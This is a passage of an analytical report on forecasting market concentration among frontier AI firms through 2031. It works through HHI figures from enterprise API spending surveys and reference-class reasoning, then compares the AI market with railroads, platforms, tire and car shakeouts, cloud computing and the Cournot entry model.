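# Choosing reference classes from past platform wars to forecast AI industry concentration

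## What is being forecast: concentration among frontier AI firms

Concentration is the share of a market's sales that goes to its few largest firms. It is very low in wheat farming, where thousands of farms each sell a small part of the crop, and as high as possible in a town with a single water company. This report is about concentration among frontier AI firms, the companies that train general-purpose models at or near the best available capability. In late 2026, Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini) receive most of the money that businesses spend on models. An official drafting rules for the industry, or a bank about to sign a long contract with one of the three, would want to know whether there will be one frontier AI firm in 2031, or four, or twenty.

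Most forecasters compare AI with an older industry, and their forecasts depend on which one they pick. Someone who picks web search expects a near-monopoly, because Google took most of that market and kept it. Someone who picks cloud computing expects three or four large firms, because Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out most of the world's shared server capacity. Someone who picks dial-up internet access may expect a commodity business, because AOL, the largest American provider in the 1990s, had little left to charge extra for once phone and cable companies sold faster connections.

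Writers on AI in 2026 are just as divided. Localogy's *ChatGPT Market Share Dips Below 50% As the AI Market Fragments* (2026) likens ChatGPT to Netflix, an early mover whose success drew many rivals. The news site The Decoder interpreted a survey of 100 executives by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz as a sign that the business market is becoming an oligopoly, a market controlled by a handful of sellers. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, expects a third strong seller to join OpenAI and Anthropic and push prices down. In the transactions Kharazian tracks for the payments company Ramp, the average price of model output had already fallen 21% in a single month.

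Some of this disagreement is about which past industry AI resembles, which is hard to settle because any industry resembles several others at once (the reference class problem). A more basic source of disagreement is that people who call the AI market concentrated are often counting different things from people who call it fragmenting.

### Shares, the HHI and two kinds of cost

A firm's market share is its percentage of all sales in a market over some period. To turn a list of shares into one number, economists square each share and add up the squares. The result is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI:

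HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding the squares of all firms' market shares, in percent. A single firm with the whole market scores 100², or 10,000. Four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500, and a hundred equal firms score 100. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index squares each firm's percentage share of the market, which gives large firms most of the weight. A firm with half the market adds 2,500 points and a firm with 2% adds 4. This is useful in a young industry, where outsiders can estimate the leaders' shares fairly well but know almost nothing about the small firms' shares.

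An HHI of 2,770 is easier to interpret as an effective number of firms, meaning the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same index. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives 3.6 firms.

The HHI still loses information. A value of about 4,070 fits a market where two firms hold 55% and 31% and a third holds 9%, but it also fits one where a single firm holds 64% and hundreds of tiny ones share the rest. A buyer unhappy with the leader is much better off in the first market. The HHI also stays the same if two firms swap places. A forecast of concentration therefore needs the leader's share and the number of sizeable firms alongside the HHI, with 10% as the cut-off for "sizeable" here.

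Few firms are likely to compete in frontier AI because training a model is a fixed cost, which is the same for one customer as for a million. Marginal cost is the cost of one more unit, here the chip time and electricity needed to answer one more request. A firm that charges only its marginal cost never earns back the cost of training, so it has to charge more than that and sell a lot. A market of a given size has room for only so many firms that do this. How much this limits the number of firms depends on the size of the training bill, and cloud computing is the best case for testing that.

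### Four layers, one of them in the forecast

The AI industry consists of at least four markets, arranged in layers. The bottom layer is chips, where Nvidia is the dominant designer. Cloud companies buy the chips and rent out computing power, which frontier AI firms use to train and run models. The top layer is applications, such as coding assistants, contract-review tools and chatbots. Each layer can have its own degree of concentration, and some companies sell in several layers, including Google, which sells in all four.

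*2025*, an annual report from the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), put business spending on generative AI in 2025 at $37 billion. Applications accounted for $19 billion, access to models for $12.5 billion, model-training infrastructure for $4.0 billion, and storage and coordination tools for $1.5 billion. The total leaves out chips and the cloud services that host models, so two of the four layers are mostly missing. Start-ups received 63% of the application spending, while three established labs had 88% of the model layer.

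The boundary between models and applications is getting harder to draw. In Menlo Ventures' next edition, *2026* (2026), business spending on deploying AI reaches an annual rate of $177 billion by September. Frontier labs take 69% of it, up from 50% a year earlier, and that share includes applications the labs sell themselves. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese business press account of the report, gives the largest example: combined spending on two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, rose from about $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, and that $24 billion is 70% of all spending on AI coding tools.

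Mixing layers can change who appears to be winning. In VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), Google is in production at 68% of enterprises in September 2026 and OpenAI at 41%, but the Google figure covers companies using "Google Cloud or Gemini", which combines a cloud and a model family. Revenue totals have the same problem. In *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, Dubach compared three widely cited figures for enterprise AI revenue from 2025, found that they differ by a factor of 40, and judged none of them wrong.

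The forecast covers only the model layer, and only sales through an API (application programming interface), the connection through which a customer's own software sends requests to a model. The customer usually pays by the token, a chunk of text about the length of a short word. A company that builds a support bot on Claude is buying through the API, whereas Tully and colleagues count ChatGPT subscriptions for staff as application purchases.

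### Enterprise spending on model APIs, 2023 to 2026

Menlo Ventures has the most usable series on this market, because it estimates shares of spending and goes back to 2023. For late 2025, Tully and colleagues gave Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. The arithmetic is short:

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770

Another 12% of the market belonged to Meta's Llama, Cohere, Mistral and a tail of smaller providers. That share would add almost nothing to the HHI if it were split among many tiny firms, and 12², or 144, if a single firm held it all. So the HHI lay between 2,770 and 2,914.

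For September 2026, Menlo Ventures has Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%:

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The remaining 5% can add 25 points at most. In one year the effective number of firms fell from about 3.5 to about 2.5.

Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) gives a longer series, in which OpenAI's share fell from 50% at the end of 2023 to 25% by the middle of 2025 and Anthropic took the lead. The table gives the lowest and highest HHI consistent with the three firms' shares at each date. The lowest treats the rest of the market as many very small firms, and the highest treats it as a single firm.

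| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | All others | HHI | Effective number of firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 12% | 50% | 7% | 31% | 2,693 to 3,654 | 2.7 to 3.7 |
| Mid-2025 | 32% | 25% | 20% | 23% | 2,049 to 2,578 | 3.9 to 4.9 |
| Late 2025 | 40% | 27% | 21% | 12% | 2,770 to 2,914 | 3.4 to 3.6 |
| September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 5% | 4,067 to 4,092 | 2.4 to 2.5 |

Concentration among frontier AI firms fell and then rose steeply, and the leading firm changed during that time. A forecaster extrapolating the trend in mid-2025 would have predicted fragmentation.

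Menlo bases these figures on surveys, not invoices. In 2025 it asked 495 American decision-makers what share of their AI work ran on each model, weighted the answers by the size of each company's use, and checked the result against public financial figures where it could. According to SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026), the 2026 survey was smaller, with roughly 400 American respondents who together control more than $4 billion of AI spending, a little over 2% of Menlo's estimated total.

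Weighting by size adds another problem, because AI spending is very lopsided. Among Ramp's customers, according to Kharazian, 1% of businesses account for 80% of the revenue going to OpenAI and Anthropic. If spending is similarly concentrated among Menlo's respondents, most of it comes from about four people, and their preferences for particular models could move the shares by many points.

Menlo is also an investor in Anthropic, as its reports disclose. A survey by Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) from January 2026, about a month after Menlo's 2025 report, gave OpenAI about 56% of enterprise spending on models, compared with 27% in Menlo's report. The Decoder points out that a16z is an investor in OpenAI, so each investor's survey puts its own company first. Different samples could explain at least part of the gap, since a16z polled only companies with revenue of $500 million or more and Menlo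 also gave weight to start-ups, but the conflict of interest remains a concern. The executives in the a16z survey expected OpenAI to take 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, which gives an HHI of at least 3,457. Both surveys therefore imply a highly concentrated market, though they differ on which company leads it.

### Other counts of the same industry

Ramp is a useful third party because it sees payments rather than surveying people about them. In October 2026, Kharazian found, 44.8% of the American businesses on its platform paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. A business that pays two vendors appears in both counts, so these figures are not market shares and should not be squared and added up to measure concentration. Only 56.8% of businesses paid any AI vendor, yet the figures for Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least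 28.6% of businesses must have paid both. That is half of all those that paid any vendor. Economists call this multi-homing, and it means that a lead in the number of customers is compatible with any split of spending.

Ramp's customers are not a cross-section of business either. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, notes that Ramp's data leave out large enterprises that use other spend-management providers. Marshall also reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to whichever model they choose, spending on OpenAI's models overtook spending on Anthropic's in the week of September 7, 2026, for the first time since February 2024. Menlo's survey, which began the next day, put Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 31%. Both results can be right, since large enterprises tend to buy through negotiated contracts or a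 cloud company's marketplace rather than through a router. Menlo's results had differed from usage data in a similar way a year earlier. Langfuse (2025), which sells software for logging model calls, found that OpenAI accounted for 55.3% of the activity it logged and Anthropic for 7.3%, while Menlo put Anthropic first with 40% that same autumn.

The gap between use and spending is widest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. In the year to September 2026, their share of the tokens that American enterprises used rose from 11% to 19%, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Price explains the difference. 岳 reports that a million tokens cost $0.13 on average from an open model and about $0.70 from a closed one, and at those prices 19% of tokens would account for 4.2% of spending. A forecaster who measures the market in dollars can therefore nearly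 ignore imitators that hold almost a fifth of it in tokens. If the three big labs split the closed 81% of tokens in the same proportions as they split spending, the HHI in tokens would be near 3,000, about a thousand points below the HHI in dollars.

The open segment is also concentrated. Moonshot's Kimi models account for 61% of American enterprise spending on open models, followed by DeepSeek with 15%, Zhipu's GLM with 11%, Meta's Llama with 7% and Alibaba's Qwen with 3%. These shares give an HHI of 4,125, slightly above that of the whole API market.

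Among consumers, ChatGPT leads by any count, but the size of its lead is uncertain. Sensor Tower (2026), which estimates app and web audiences, found that ChatGPT's share of unique users fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. Hale's *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (2026) gives Sensor Tower's shares for May as 46.4% for ChatGPT, 27.7% for Gemini and 10.3% for Claude. ChatGPT's share of web visits to AI sites also fell, from about 76% in June 2025 to roughly 53% in May 2026, according to estimates in Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026). It had recovered to 56.6% by October, according to Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026).

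The decline in ChatGPT's share mostly disappears when share is measured by sessions. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) covers an estimate for September 2026 that adds up website visits and app sessions across six chatbots. ChatGPT has more than 81% and no rival reaches 10%. The estimate draws on Similarweb data, as Momentic's web figures do, so the gap between 57% and 81% comes largely from whether an analyst includes the phone app. Session counts also give more weight to people who open ChatGPT many times a day, unlike user counts, which count each person once.

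| Market and unit | Leader's share | HHI from the published shares | Firms above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise API spending, September 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | Anthropic, 55% | 4,067 | 2 |
| Enterprise spending on open-weight models, September 2026 (岳) | Moonshot, 61% | 4,125 | 3 |
| Chatbot users, web and app, May 2026 (Hale) | ChatGPT, 46.4% | 3,026 | 3 |
| Chatbot web visits, October 2026 (Momentic) | ChatGPT, 56.6% | 3,951 | 3 |
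| Chatbot sessions, web and app, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | ChatGPT, over 81% | over 6,561 | 1 |

All five rows describe AI models in the same six months. An analyst can accurately cite the last row to support a story of monopoly or the user figures to support one of a contest among three firms.

### The forecast question

The forecast covers enterprise spending on model APIs at the end of 2031. It predicts the HHI, the leader's share, and the number of firms with more than 10%. The starting values, from September 2026, are an HHI of about 4,070, a leader's share of 55%, and two firms above 10%.

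Spending is the right unit because revenue pays for the next training run. A model with a fifth of the tokens and a twenty-fifth of the money is important to its users, but it does little to keep its developer at the frontier. Enterprise buyers are easier to track than consumers, most of whom pay nothing. To make the question answerable, a sale counts for the company that trained the model, even when the customer buys it through Amazon or Microsoft, and companies under one owner count as one firm. If Menlo's series still exists in 2031 and nobody has published audited revenues by then, the forecast will be judged by that series, despite Menlo's interest as an investor.

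The choice has two drawbacks. Google's 9% is so close to the threshold that a slightly different sample would have made the starting count three, which is one reason to forecast the HHI as well. The larger risk is that the API market becomes less important. If frontier firms come to sell mostly finished agents, as the growth of Claude Code and Codex suggests they might, API spending in 2031 could be a side business, and shares of it would be a poor measure of who dominates AI.

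### The case record

To compare older industries, a forecaster needs the same facts about each one. Each case record gives the leader's market share and the number of firms with a share above 10% at about 5, 10 and 20 years after the market began. It also records what ended the leader's position, if anything did. The leader is the largest firm at each date, whether or not it won in the end. A market begins when customers can first buy the product in roughly its later form.

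The ages matter because people remember industries as they ended up. A forecaster who compares AI today with Google's search business after two decades assumes the conclusion, because they already know who survived. The fair comparison is with search when it was as young as AI is now and its outcome was still open.

Young markets also behave differently, mainly because they grow so fast. Business spending on deploying AI rose 5.4-fold in the year to September 2026. When a market grows that fast, shares can swing widely without any customer leaving a provider. Google's API share fell from 21% to 9%, but if API spending grew in line with the total, Google's API revenue more than doubled. In a market growing 5% a year, the same fall in share would mean customers were leaving.

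The start of the AI market could be dated to 2020, when OpenAI opened its first commercial API, or to November 2022, when it launched ChatGPT. Depending on the choice, the market will be four to six years old in late 2026 and nine to eleven years old at the end of 2031. These ages are close to the five-year and ten-year entries in the record, so each past industry shows what a market looked like at about the age AI has reached and what had become of it five years later. The twenty-year entry lies beyond the forecast, but it helps distinguish leaders that fell slowly from those that never fell.

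## What a reference class is, and why several always fit

A forecaster with a record of past industries still needs a rule for using it to make predictions about AI. The best-known rule, from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, is to find out how similar cases ended before studying the details of the new one. Forecasters call this the outside view. The inside view starts with the details of the case itself, such as a company's plans, products and rivals, and makes a prediction from those.

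Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, explained the rule with a publisher who has to guess the sales of a new book. The publisher likes the manuscript and expects it to sell 12,000 copies, but books of that type sell 4,000 on average. How far to trust the publisher's judgment depends on how good it has been. Suppose that, given any two manuscripts, the publisher can say which will sell more 80% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, so Kahneman and Tversky rescale the score to run from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect foresight:

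2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6

The publisher should then move 60% of the way from the average to the original guess:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800

A publisher who could only guess would score 0 and should predict 4,000 for every book.

People rarely do this unprompted, even when they know the relevant history. In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes a team he led in the 1970s that was writing a school textbook on decision-making. After a year's work, the members privately estimated that the rest would take between one and a half and two and a half years. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum design, how long similar teams had taken from that point. Fox recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the others had needed seven to ten years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, which was in line with everyone else's. The team finished eight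 years later.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke. He defends the outside view more generally because it tells a forecaster roughly where the answer lies, "if the reference class is properly chosen". Choosing that class is most of the difficulty in forecasting AI industry concentration.

### Frequencies and mechanisms

A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster counts. Fox's class was curriculum teams, and he could say that 40% abandoned their projects, but not why. An analogy compares the present with a single past case and suggests a cause. For example, someone might say that AI will end up like web search because every query helps the leader improve. That one case can't show how often the cause produces a monopoly.

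People often present an analogy as if it were a reference class. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, an essay on a forum about reasoning and AI, Kokotajlo (2021) lists things that forum members called "the outside view", including extending a trend line, deferring to experts, averaging several methods and dismissing an idea because it sounds weird. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class, and worries that in the other 80%, people gain credibility from a method they aren't using. He recommends dropping the term and naming the method instead.

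A reviewer replied that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy", and that it is enough to ask speakers what they mean. That seems right, and the question is easy to ask here. An analyst who says that, on the outside view, technology markets end with one winner should be able to list the markets and say how many did. If the only example is Google, the analyst is arguing by analogy.

### One product, four classes

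Fox could have counted other kinds of projects. The textbook was also a project of Israel's Ministry of Education, a book by university researchers and a first attempt by most of its authors. Each description puts it in a different class, possibly with a different failure rate. Every case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and a forecaster cannot tell from the data alone which class to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

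The problem is just as bad for ChatGPT, which fits at least four descriptions.

| Description of ChatGPT | Past markets in that class | How those markets ended |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer internet service | Web search, social networks | One firm with most of the use |
| Capital-intensive infrastructure | Railroads, electricity, fiber networks | A few large owners or regional monopolies, often with poor returns |
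| Research-intensive product | Prescription drugs | Many firms, none dominant |
| Software platform | Desktop and phone operating systems | One or two firms |

All four descriptions of ChatGPT are accurate, so we can't choose among them by checking the facts. Combining them into one class leaves no cases to count, because no past market consisted of consumer internet services that were also capital-intensive, research-intensive and open to outside developers.

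The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This works when each class contains the next, as 50-year-olds include 50-year-old smokers. It doesn't help when classes only overlap, as research-intensive products and software platforms do, because neither is narrower than the other. Kahneman and Tversky described the trade-off between narrowness and sample size in publishing. Hardcover novels are a large class but may have little in common, while an author's previous novels are a closer match but a tiny sample.

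Relying on judgment instead of frequencies doesn't avoid the problem either. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that rival accounts of probability, including those that treat it as a degree of belief, face their own versions of it. A forecaster whose gut feeling is 30% still had to think of AI as some kind of thing to arrive at that number. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone estimating many probabilities at once, but cannot solve it for a single case, such as the concentration of the AI industry in 2031.

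### What an analogy has to get right

Since counting can't settle the choice of class, a forecaster has to argue that some features matter more than others. An argument from analogy does this in four premises:

1. The past industry had feature F.
2. F caused the outcome.
3. AI has F.
4. Nothing else about AI stops F from having the same effect.

If all four are true, AI should end up the same way. When this reasoning fails, it is usually because F was chosen for its surface similarity, meaning a resemblance in how two things look or who uses them. ChatGPT and Google Search both offer a box in which hundreds of millions of people type questions, usually for free. Structural similarity is a resemblance in the costs, demand or technology that determine how many firms a market can hold. Selling access to a model looks nothing like selling electricity, but both sellers build expensive plant and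 then charge by the unit. The two kinds of similarity can be told apart by asking whether the past market would have ended differently without the feature. Google would probably have won without the search box, so the box is a surface similarity.

The infrastructure class is a good test of the four premises because two accounts of it give mostly the same history but different causes.

### Six infrastructure industries

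Narayanan and Kapur (2026), in *Up the Stack*, compared AI with six industries that needed huge investment: railroads, electricity, telecoms, cloud computing, chip fabrication and commercial aviation. In four of them, the builders failed to keep most of the value they created. Fiber companies in the late 1990s expanded capacity 186,000-fold in seven years, prices crashed, and investors lost roughly $2 trillion. Airlines typically keep 2% to 4% of their revenue as profit, which often doesn't cover their cost of capital. The two exceptions are cloud computing, whose providers made it expensive for customers to leave, and chip fabrication, where the Taiwanese company TSMC has a near-monopoly on the most advanced chips.

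Narayanan and Kapur conclude that selling access to models will be a poor business once the technology matures. Here F is the sale of an interchangeable service by firms with similar costs. The two also rely on a result from economic theory, the Bertrand paradox, in which firms that sell identical products and compete on price undercut each other until the price equals marginal cost.

Of the past industries, airlines more or less had the feature. Railroads fit less well because many towns had only one line, and Narayanan and Kapur themselves mention that local monopolies gave railroads some protection. By the early 1900s, seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of American track mileage.

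**Did the feature cause the outcome?** That last figure comes from *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, an earlier essay by Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton, that Narayanan and Kapur discuss. Kshirsagar gives regulation much of the credit for the gains going to farms and factories. Railroads charged by weight and distance, and after regulators gained real power over rates, railroads couldn't raise the price for a farmer who was doing well. They also couldn't see which farms were profitable and weren't equipped to run farms themselves. Electricity companies faced similar limits with factories.

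Kshirsagar's explanation fits the six industries surprisingly well. American regulators controlled prices at some point in railroads, electricity, telecoms and aviation, the four where builders lost out, but never in cloud computing or chip fabrication. However, the United States stopped regulating air fares after 1978, and airline margins are still thin. In telecoms, fiber prices crashed because companies had built far too much fiber. Regulation probably explains a good deal about railroads and electricity and much less about telecoms and aviation. Six cases are too few to be more precise, because almost any feature that the four losers share will look like the cause.

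Narayanan and Kapur say that the leading models perform similarly, that rivals copy each other's methods quickly, and that customers can switch easily. But buyers in 2026 do not treat all models as the same. They pay more than five times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones, and Anthropic's share of API spending rose by 15 points in a year. Shares could move that fast only if switching were easy, but customers would have little reason to switch between identical products. The current figures don't refute Narayanan and Kapur, who are describing a later period when progress at the frontier has slowed. Their forecast depends on that slowdown, and nobody knows whether it will have happened by 2031.

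Narayanan and Kapur think something else blocks the effect. They expect AI labs to escape thin margins by selling finished products and agents that companies build their work around. Kshirsagar points to another difference, which is that AI chips have a much shorter useful life than railroad track. Track lasted for decades, so a bankrupt line's track could go on serving the region under a new owner. Kshirsagar puts the useful life of AI chips at one to three years. After a crash, a newcomer could buy old chips cheaply but couldn't compete with them, and only companies with large cash flows, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, could afford to keep replacing theirs.

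Narayanan and Kapur expect several firms to stay at the frontier, while Kshirsagar expects a few cloud companies and their partners to control the industry. Neither account set out to forecast the number of firms, though, and the history of railroads shows that poor returns and high concentration can go together. Even a forecast of returns depends on which industries are in the class. The builders lost out in four of the six industries, but in only one of three if a forecaster keeps only the periods without price regulation, which leaves airlines after 1978, cloud computing and chip fabrication.

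### All new products

A much wider class is new products in general. In 1982 the economists Michael Gort and Steven Klepper published a study of 46 of them and divided their histories into five stages by net entry, the number of firms entering a market minus the number leaving. In the first stage, a few firms sell the product. In the second, many more enter, and in the third, entry and exit balance. The fourth is a shakeout, in which many firms leave and few enter. In the fifth, the number of firms settles down.

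Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, repeated the exercise with data up to 1991 on 33 products and found that the number of firms rose and then fell in 25 of them. Agarwal gives the age at which the number peaked for 26 products, and the median is 25 years. Only three (electric shavers, freezers and nuclear reactors) had peaked by age 11, and the AI market will be at most 11 years old at the end of 2031. A forecaster who knew nothing else would expect the number of AI sellers to still be rising then.

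A rising number of sellers doesn't mean low concentration, because Agarwal counted every manufacturer in a trade directory, however small. Klepper, in *Entry and Entrants in Innovative New Industries*, adds the leaders' shares for some famous American cases:

| Industry | Producers at the peak | Producers after the shakeout | Leaders' share in 1930 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 272 | 9 | Three firms, over 80% |
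| Tires | 278 | 43 | Four firms, over 70% |
| Televisions | 105 | 21 | Not applicable |

Even if the three carmakers had been equal in size, their HHI would have been above 2,100. The equivalent figure for tires is about 1,200. Both industries were more than 30 years old by then. The HHI for enterprise spending on model APIs has reached about 4,070 in four to six years, so AI is either concentrating unusually early or doesn't belong with cars and tires.

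Klepper argues that shakeouts happen because research is more profitable for large firms, which can spread the cost of each improvement over more sales. Large firms therefore improve faster and grow larger, until newcomers can no longer catch up. Early entry greatly improves a firm's chance of becoming a leader. Of the 105 firms that started making tires between 1901 and 1911, 11 became leaders, compared with 5 of the 406 that started between 1912 and 1925. In televisions, 7 of the 72 entrants from 1946 to 1948 became leaders, compared with 1 of the 84 that came later.

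The implications for AI depend on how long "early" lasts. For televisions, the early period ended after about three years. If AI follows that pattern, the leading AI firms of 2031 are already in the market. For tires, it lasted until about 15 years after Goodrich made the first American car tire in 1896, and on that pattern a future AI leader might not exist yet.

Klepper says he also chose these industries because their shakeouts were extreme. They show how far a shakeout can go and shouldn't be treated as typical.

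### The platforms that failed

People who forecast the future of AI from past "platform wars" have a similar selection problem, usually without noticing it. A platform is a product that brings together separate groups, such as drivers and passengers, or that other companies build on, such as an operating system. People remember the contests that somebody won. If most of the rivals failed and no dominant company emerged, few people outside the industry heard of the market, so forecasters don't think of it when they look for a precedent. Statisticians call this survivorship bias.

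Yoffie, Gawer and Cusumano (2019, reprinted in BusinessDay) found 43 platform companies among the world's 2,000 largest public companies. They then searched the previous 20 years for failed American platforms that had competed with those companies, and found 209. By that count, 43 of 252 platforms succeeded, or 17%. Half of the failures lasted three years or less, according to a summary of the study by Wladawsky-Berger (2019).

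The 17% is rough. It omits many failures that left no trace, which makes the true rate lower, and platforms that survived without becoming giants, which makes the true rate higher. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Business Ecosystems Rise (and Often Fall)* separately counts business ecosystems, which are groups of companies that depend on a shared platform. Fewer than 15% achieved lasting success, and about three-quarters failed, roughly the failure rate of small businesses over their first 15 years.

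The platform data can also be split into several reference classes. Yoffie, Gawer and Cusumano separate transaction platforms, which match buyers with sellers, from innovation platforms, which outside developers build on. Wladawsky-Berger reports 25 successes and 174 failures for transaction platforms, 18 successes and 21 failures for innovation platforms, and 14 failures that combined both types. The success rate is 13% for transaction platforms and 46% for innovation platforms, or 34% if all the combined failures count as innovation platforms. A model sold through an API is much closer to an innovation platform, so an AI company that uses the overall rate of 17% is probably too pessimistic about its chances.

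All these rates describe companies, but a forecast of concentration needs rates for markets. Ten failures and one success in one market could mean a monopoly, while ten failures spread over ten markets could mean that nobody dominated any of them. Nobody seems to have counted by market, but a forecaster can deliberately look for contests without a winner. In *Digital platforms*, an article about the same research, Eastwood gives the example of video game consoles. Nintendo, Sony and Microsoft sold their machines so cheaply that many players bought more than one, so developers released games for several consoles and none of the three dominated.

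Famous winners can also mislead forecasters who look at them too early. Microsoft's Internet Explorer had about 95% of the browser market in 2004, and commentators declared the browser wars over. Eastwood writes that its share had fallen to 5% by 2016.

### The claim that AI is unprecedented

Some people reject all these classes because no earlier product could do intellectual work or help design its own successor. They may be right that AI is unlike anything before it, but people tend to think this about whatever they are working on, as the textbook team did. *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) found that decision-makers have a strong tendency to treat their problems as unique and neglect the statistics of the past.

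Kahneman and Tversky suggest changing the quantity being forecast. Two development projects may have nothing in common technically, so their costs are hard to compare, but both have a budget and can overrun it by some percentage. The same approach works for AI. No past industry sold anything like a frontier model, but each had a leader with some market share ten years after the industry began.

Changing the quantity doesn't help if the unprecedented feature would itself change the outcome. The serious version of the objection is that one lab's models might become so good at AI research that the lab pulls far ahead of everyone else. The histories of the railroad and tire industries contain no information about that. Kokotajlo similarly thinks the lack of any past takeoff like this is a reason against using the outside view, rather than a reason to rely on it as some people claim, because the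 method gets better with more past cases.

Narayanan and Kapur call this scenario highly implausible and leave the argument for a longer paper. In the essay, they note that many policymakers and investors aren't comfortable betting on it. That discomfort is a good reason to plan for other outcomes, but it isn't evidence about how likely a takeoff is.

Kahneman and Tversky warn that experts often make forecasts on the unstated assumption that conditions will stay normal, and so give ranges that are too narrow. A forecaster can deal with this by stating the assumption and giving the exception its own probability. Suppose past industries imply a 5% chance that one firm will have more than 90% of the market in 2031. The forecaster also thinks there is a 10% chance that one lab's research runs away from the others, and that if it does, the chance of such a monopoly is 50%:

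0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 50% = 9.5%

The 5% still comes from past industries. But more than half of the final figure comes from a scenario they provide no evidence about, so two forecasters who agree on every historical case could reasonably reach very different figures.

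## Fixed costs and the number of firms: cloud computing

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects AI to end up like cloud computing, with three or perhaps four large firms, because both industries cost too much for most companies to enter. His analogy depends on high fixed costs. Economists have worked out that how much fixed costs limit the number of firms depends on how large the costs are compared with the market and whether they grow as the market grows.

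### Natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it more cheaply than two or more firms can. Economists define this through a property of costs called subadditivity. Let C(Q) be the cost of making a quantity Q. Costs are subadditive if splitting the quantity between two firms always raises the total bill:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

Water supply is the usual example, because a second company would have to lay a second set of pipes under the same streets.

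High fixed costs don't guarantee subadditivity. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives the example of a ping-pong ball factory that costs $100 million to build and can make at most a billion balls, at a cent each. If people want a billion balls, one firm can supply them for $110 million, while two firms with a factory each would spend $210 million. If people want two billion, someone has to build a second factory. The total is then $220 million whether one firm owns both factories or two firms own one each, so a single firm has no cost advantage.

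A trained model has no such limit. A lab that needs more capacity can rent more chips and copy the model onto them for almost nothing. One lab can therefore always serve a market more cheaply than two labs that each train their own model, so AI's costs are subadditive by the strict definition. Goldstein and Salib conclude that AI is not a natural monopoly because they compare the duplicated cost with the size of the market. Their rough figures for OpenAI are $1 billion to train a model and $5 billion to run it, so one lab would spend $6 billion and two labs sharing the same customers would spend $7 billion. Buyers could easily gain more than $1 billion from having a choice of supplier.

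Whether both labs survive depends on how they compete. If their models are identical and they compete on price, the price falls to marginal cost (the Bertrand paradox), and neither lab earns back its training cost. A company that foresees this won't enter, so intense price competition leads to fewer firms. A forecaster who expects models to become a commodity should also expect most labs to stop training them.

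### The Cournot entry formula

Cournot published a gentler model of competition in 1838. In it, firms choose how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where buyers will take the total output. Each firm limits its output a little because producing more lowers the price of everything it sells. The price therefore stays above marginal cost, but the gap narrows as more firms join.

Suppose the price is P = a − bQ, where Q is total output, and each unit costs c to make. A firm that produces q earns (a − bQ − c)q before fixed costs. It expands until one more unit would add nothing to its profit, which happens when

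a − bQ − c = bq

The left side is the firm's margin on each unit. With n identical firms, Q = nq, so q = (a − c) / (b(n + 1)). Multiplying the margin bq by the quantity q gives each firm's profit before fixed costs:

bq² = S / (n + 1)², where S = (a − c)² / b

S measures the size of the market. It doubles if the number of customers doubles, and it equals four times the profit of a single firm with no rivals. New firms keep entering while this profit exceeds the fixed cost F. Entry stops when S / (n + 1)² = F, so the number of firms is

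n = √(S/F) − 1

If the ratio of market size to fixed cost (S/F) is 25, the market has room for four firms. If the fixed cost then rises fourfold and the market doesn't grow, S/F drops to 6.25 and the number of firms (n) drops to 1.5, which leaves room for one firm. If the market also grows fourfold, S/F returns to 25 and four firms fit again. If only the market grew fourfold, there would be room for nine.

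The square root appears because an entrant both takes some of the other firms' customers and lowers the price that their remaining customers pay.

A variant of the model is easier to use with real data because S is the market's total sales. It assumes that buyers spend the same total whatever the price. Each firm's profit before fixed costs is then S/n², and the formula becomes n = √(S/F).

### Sunk costs that grow with the market

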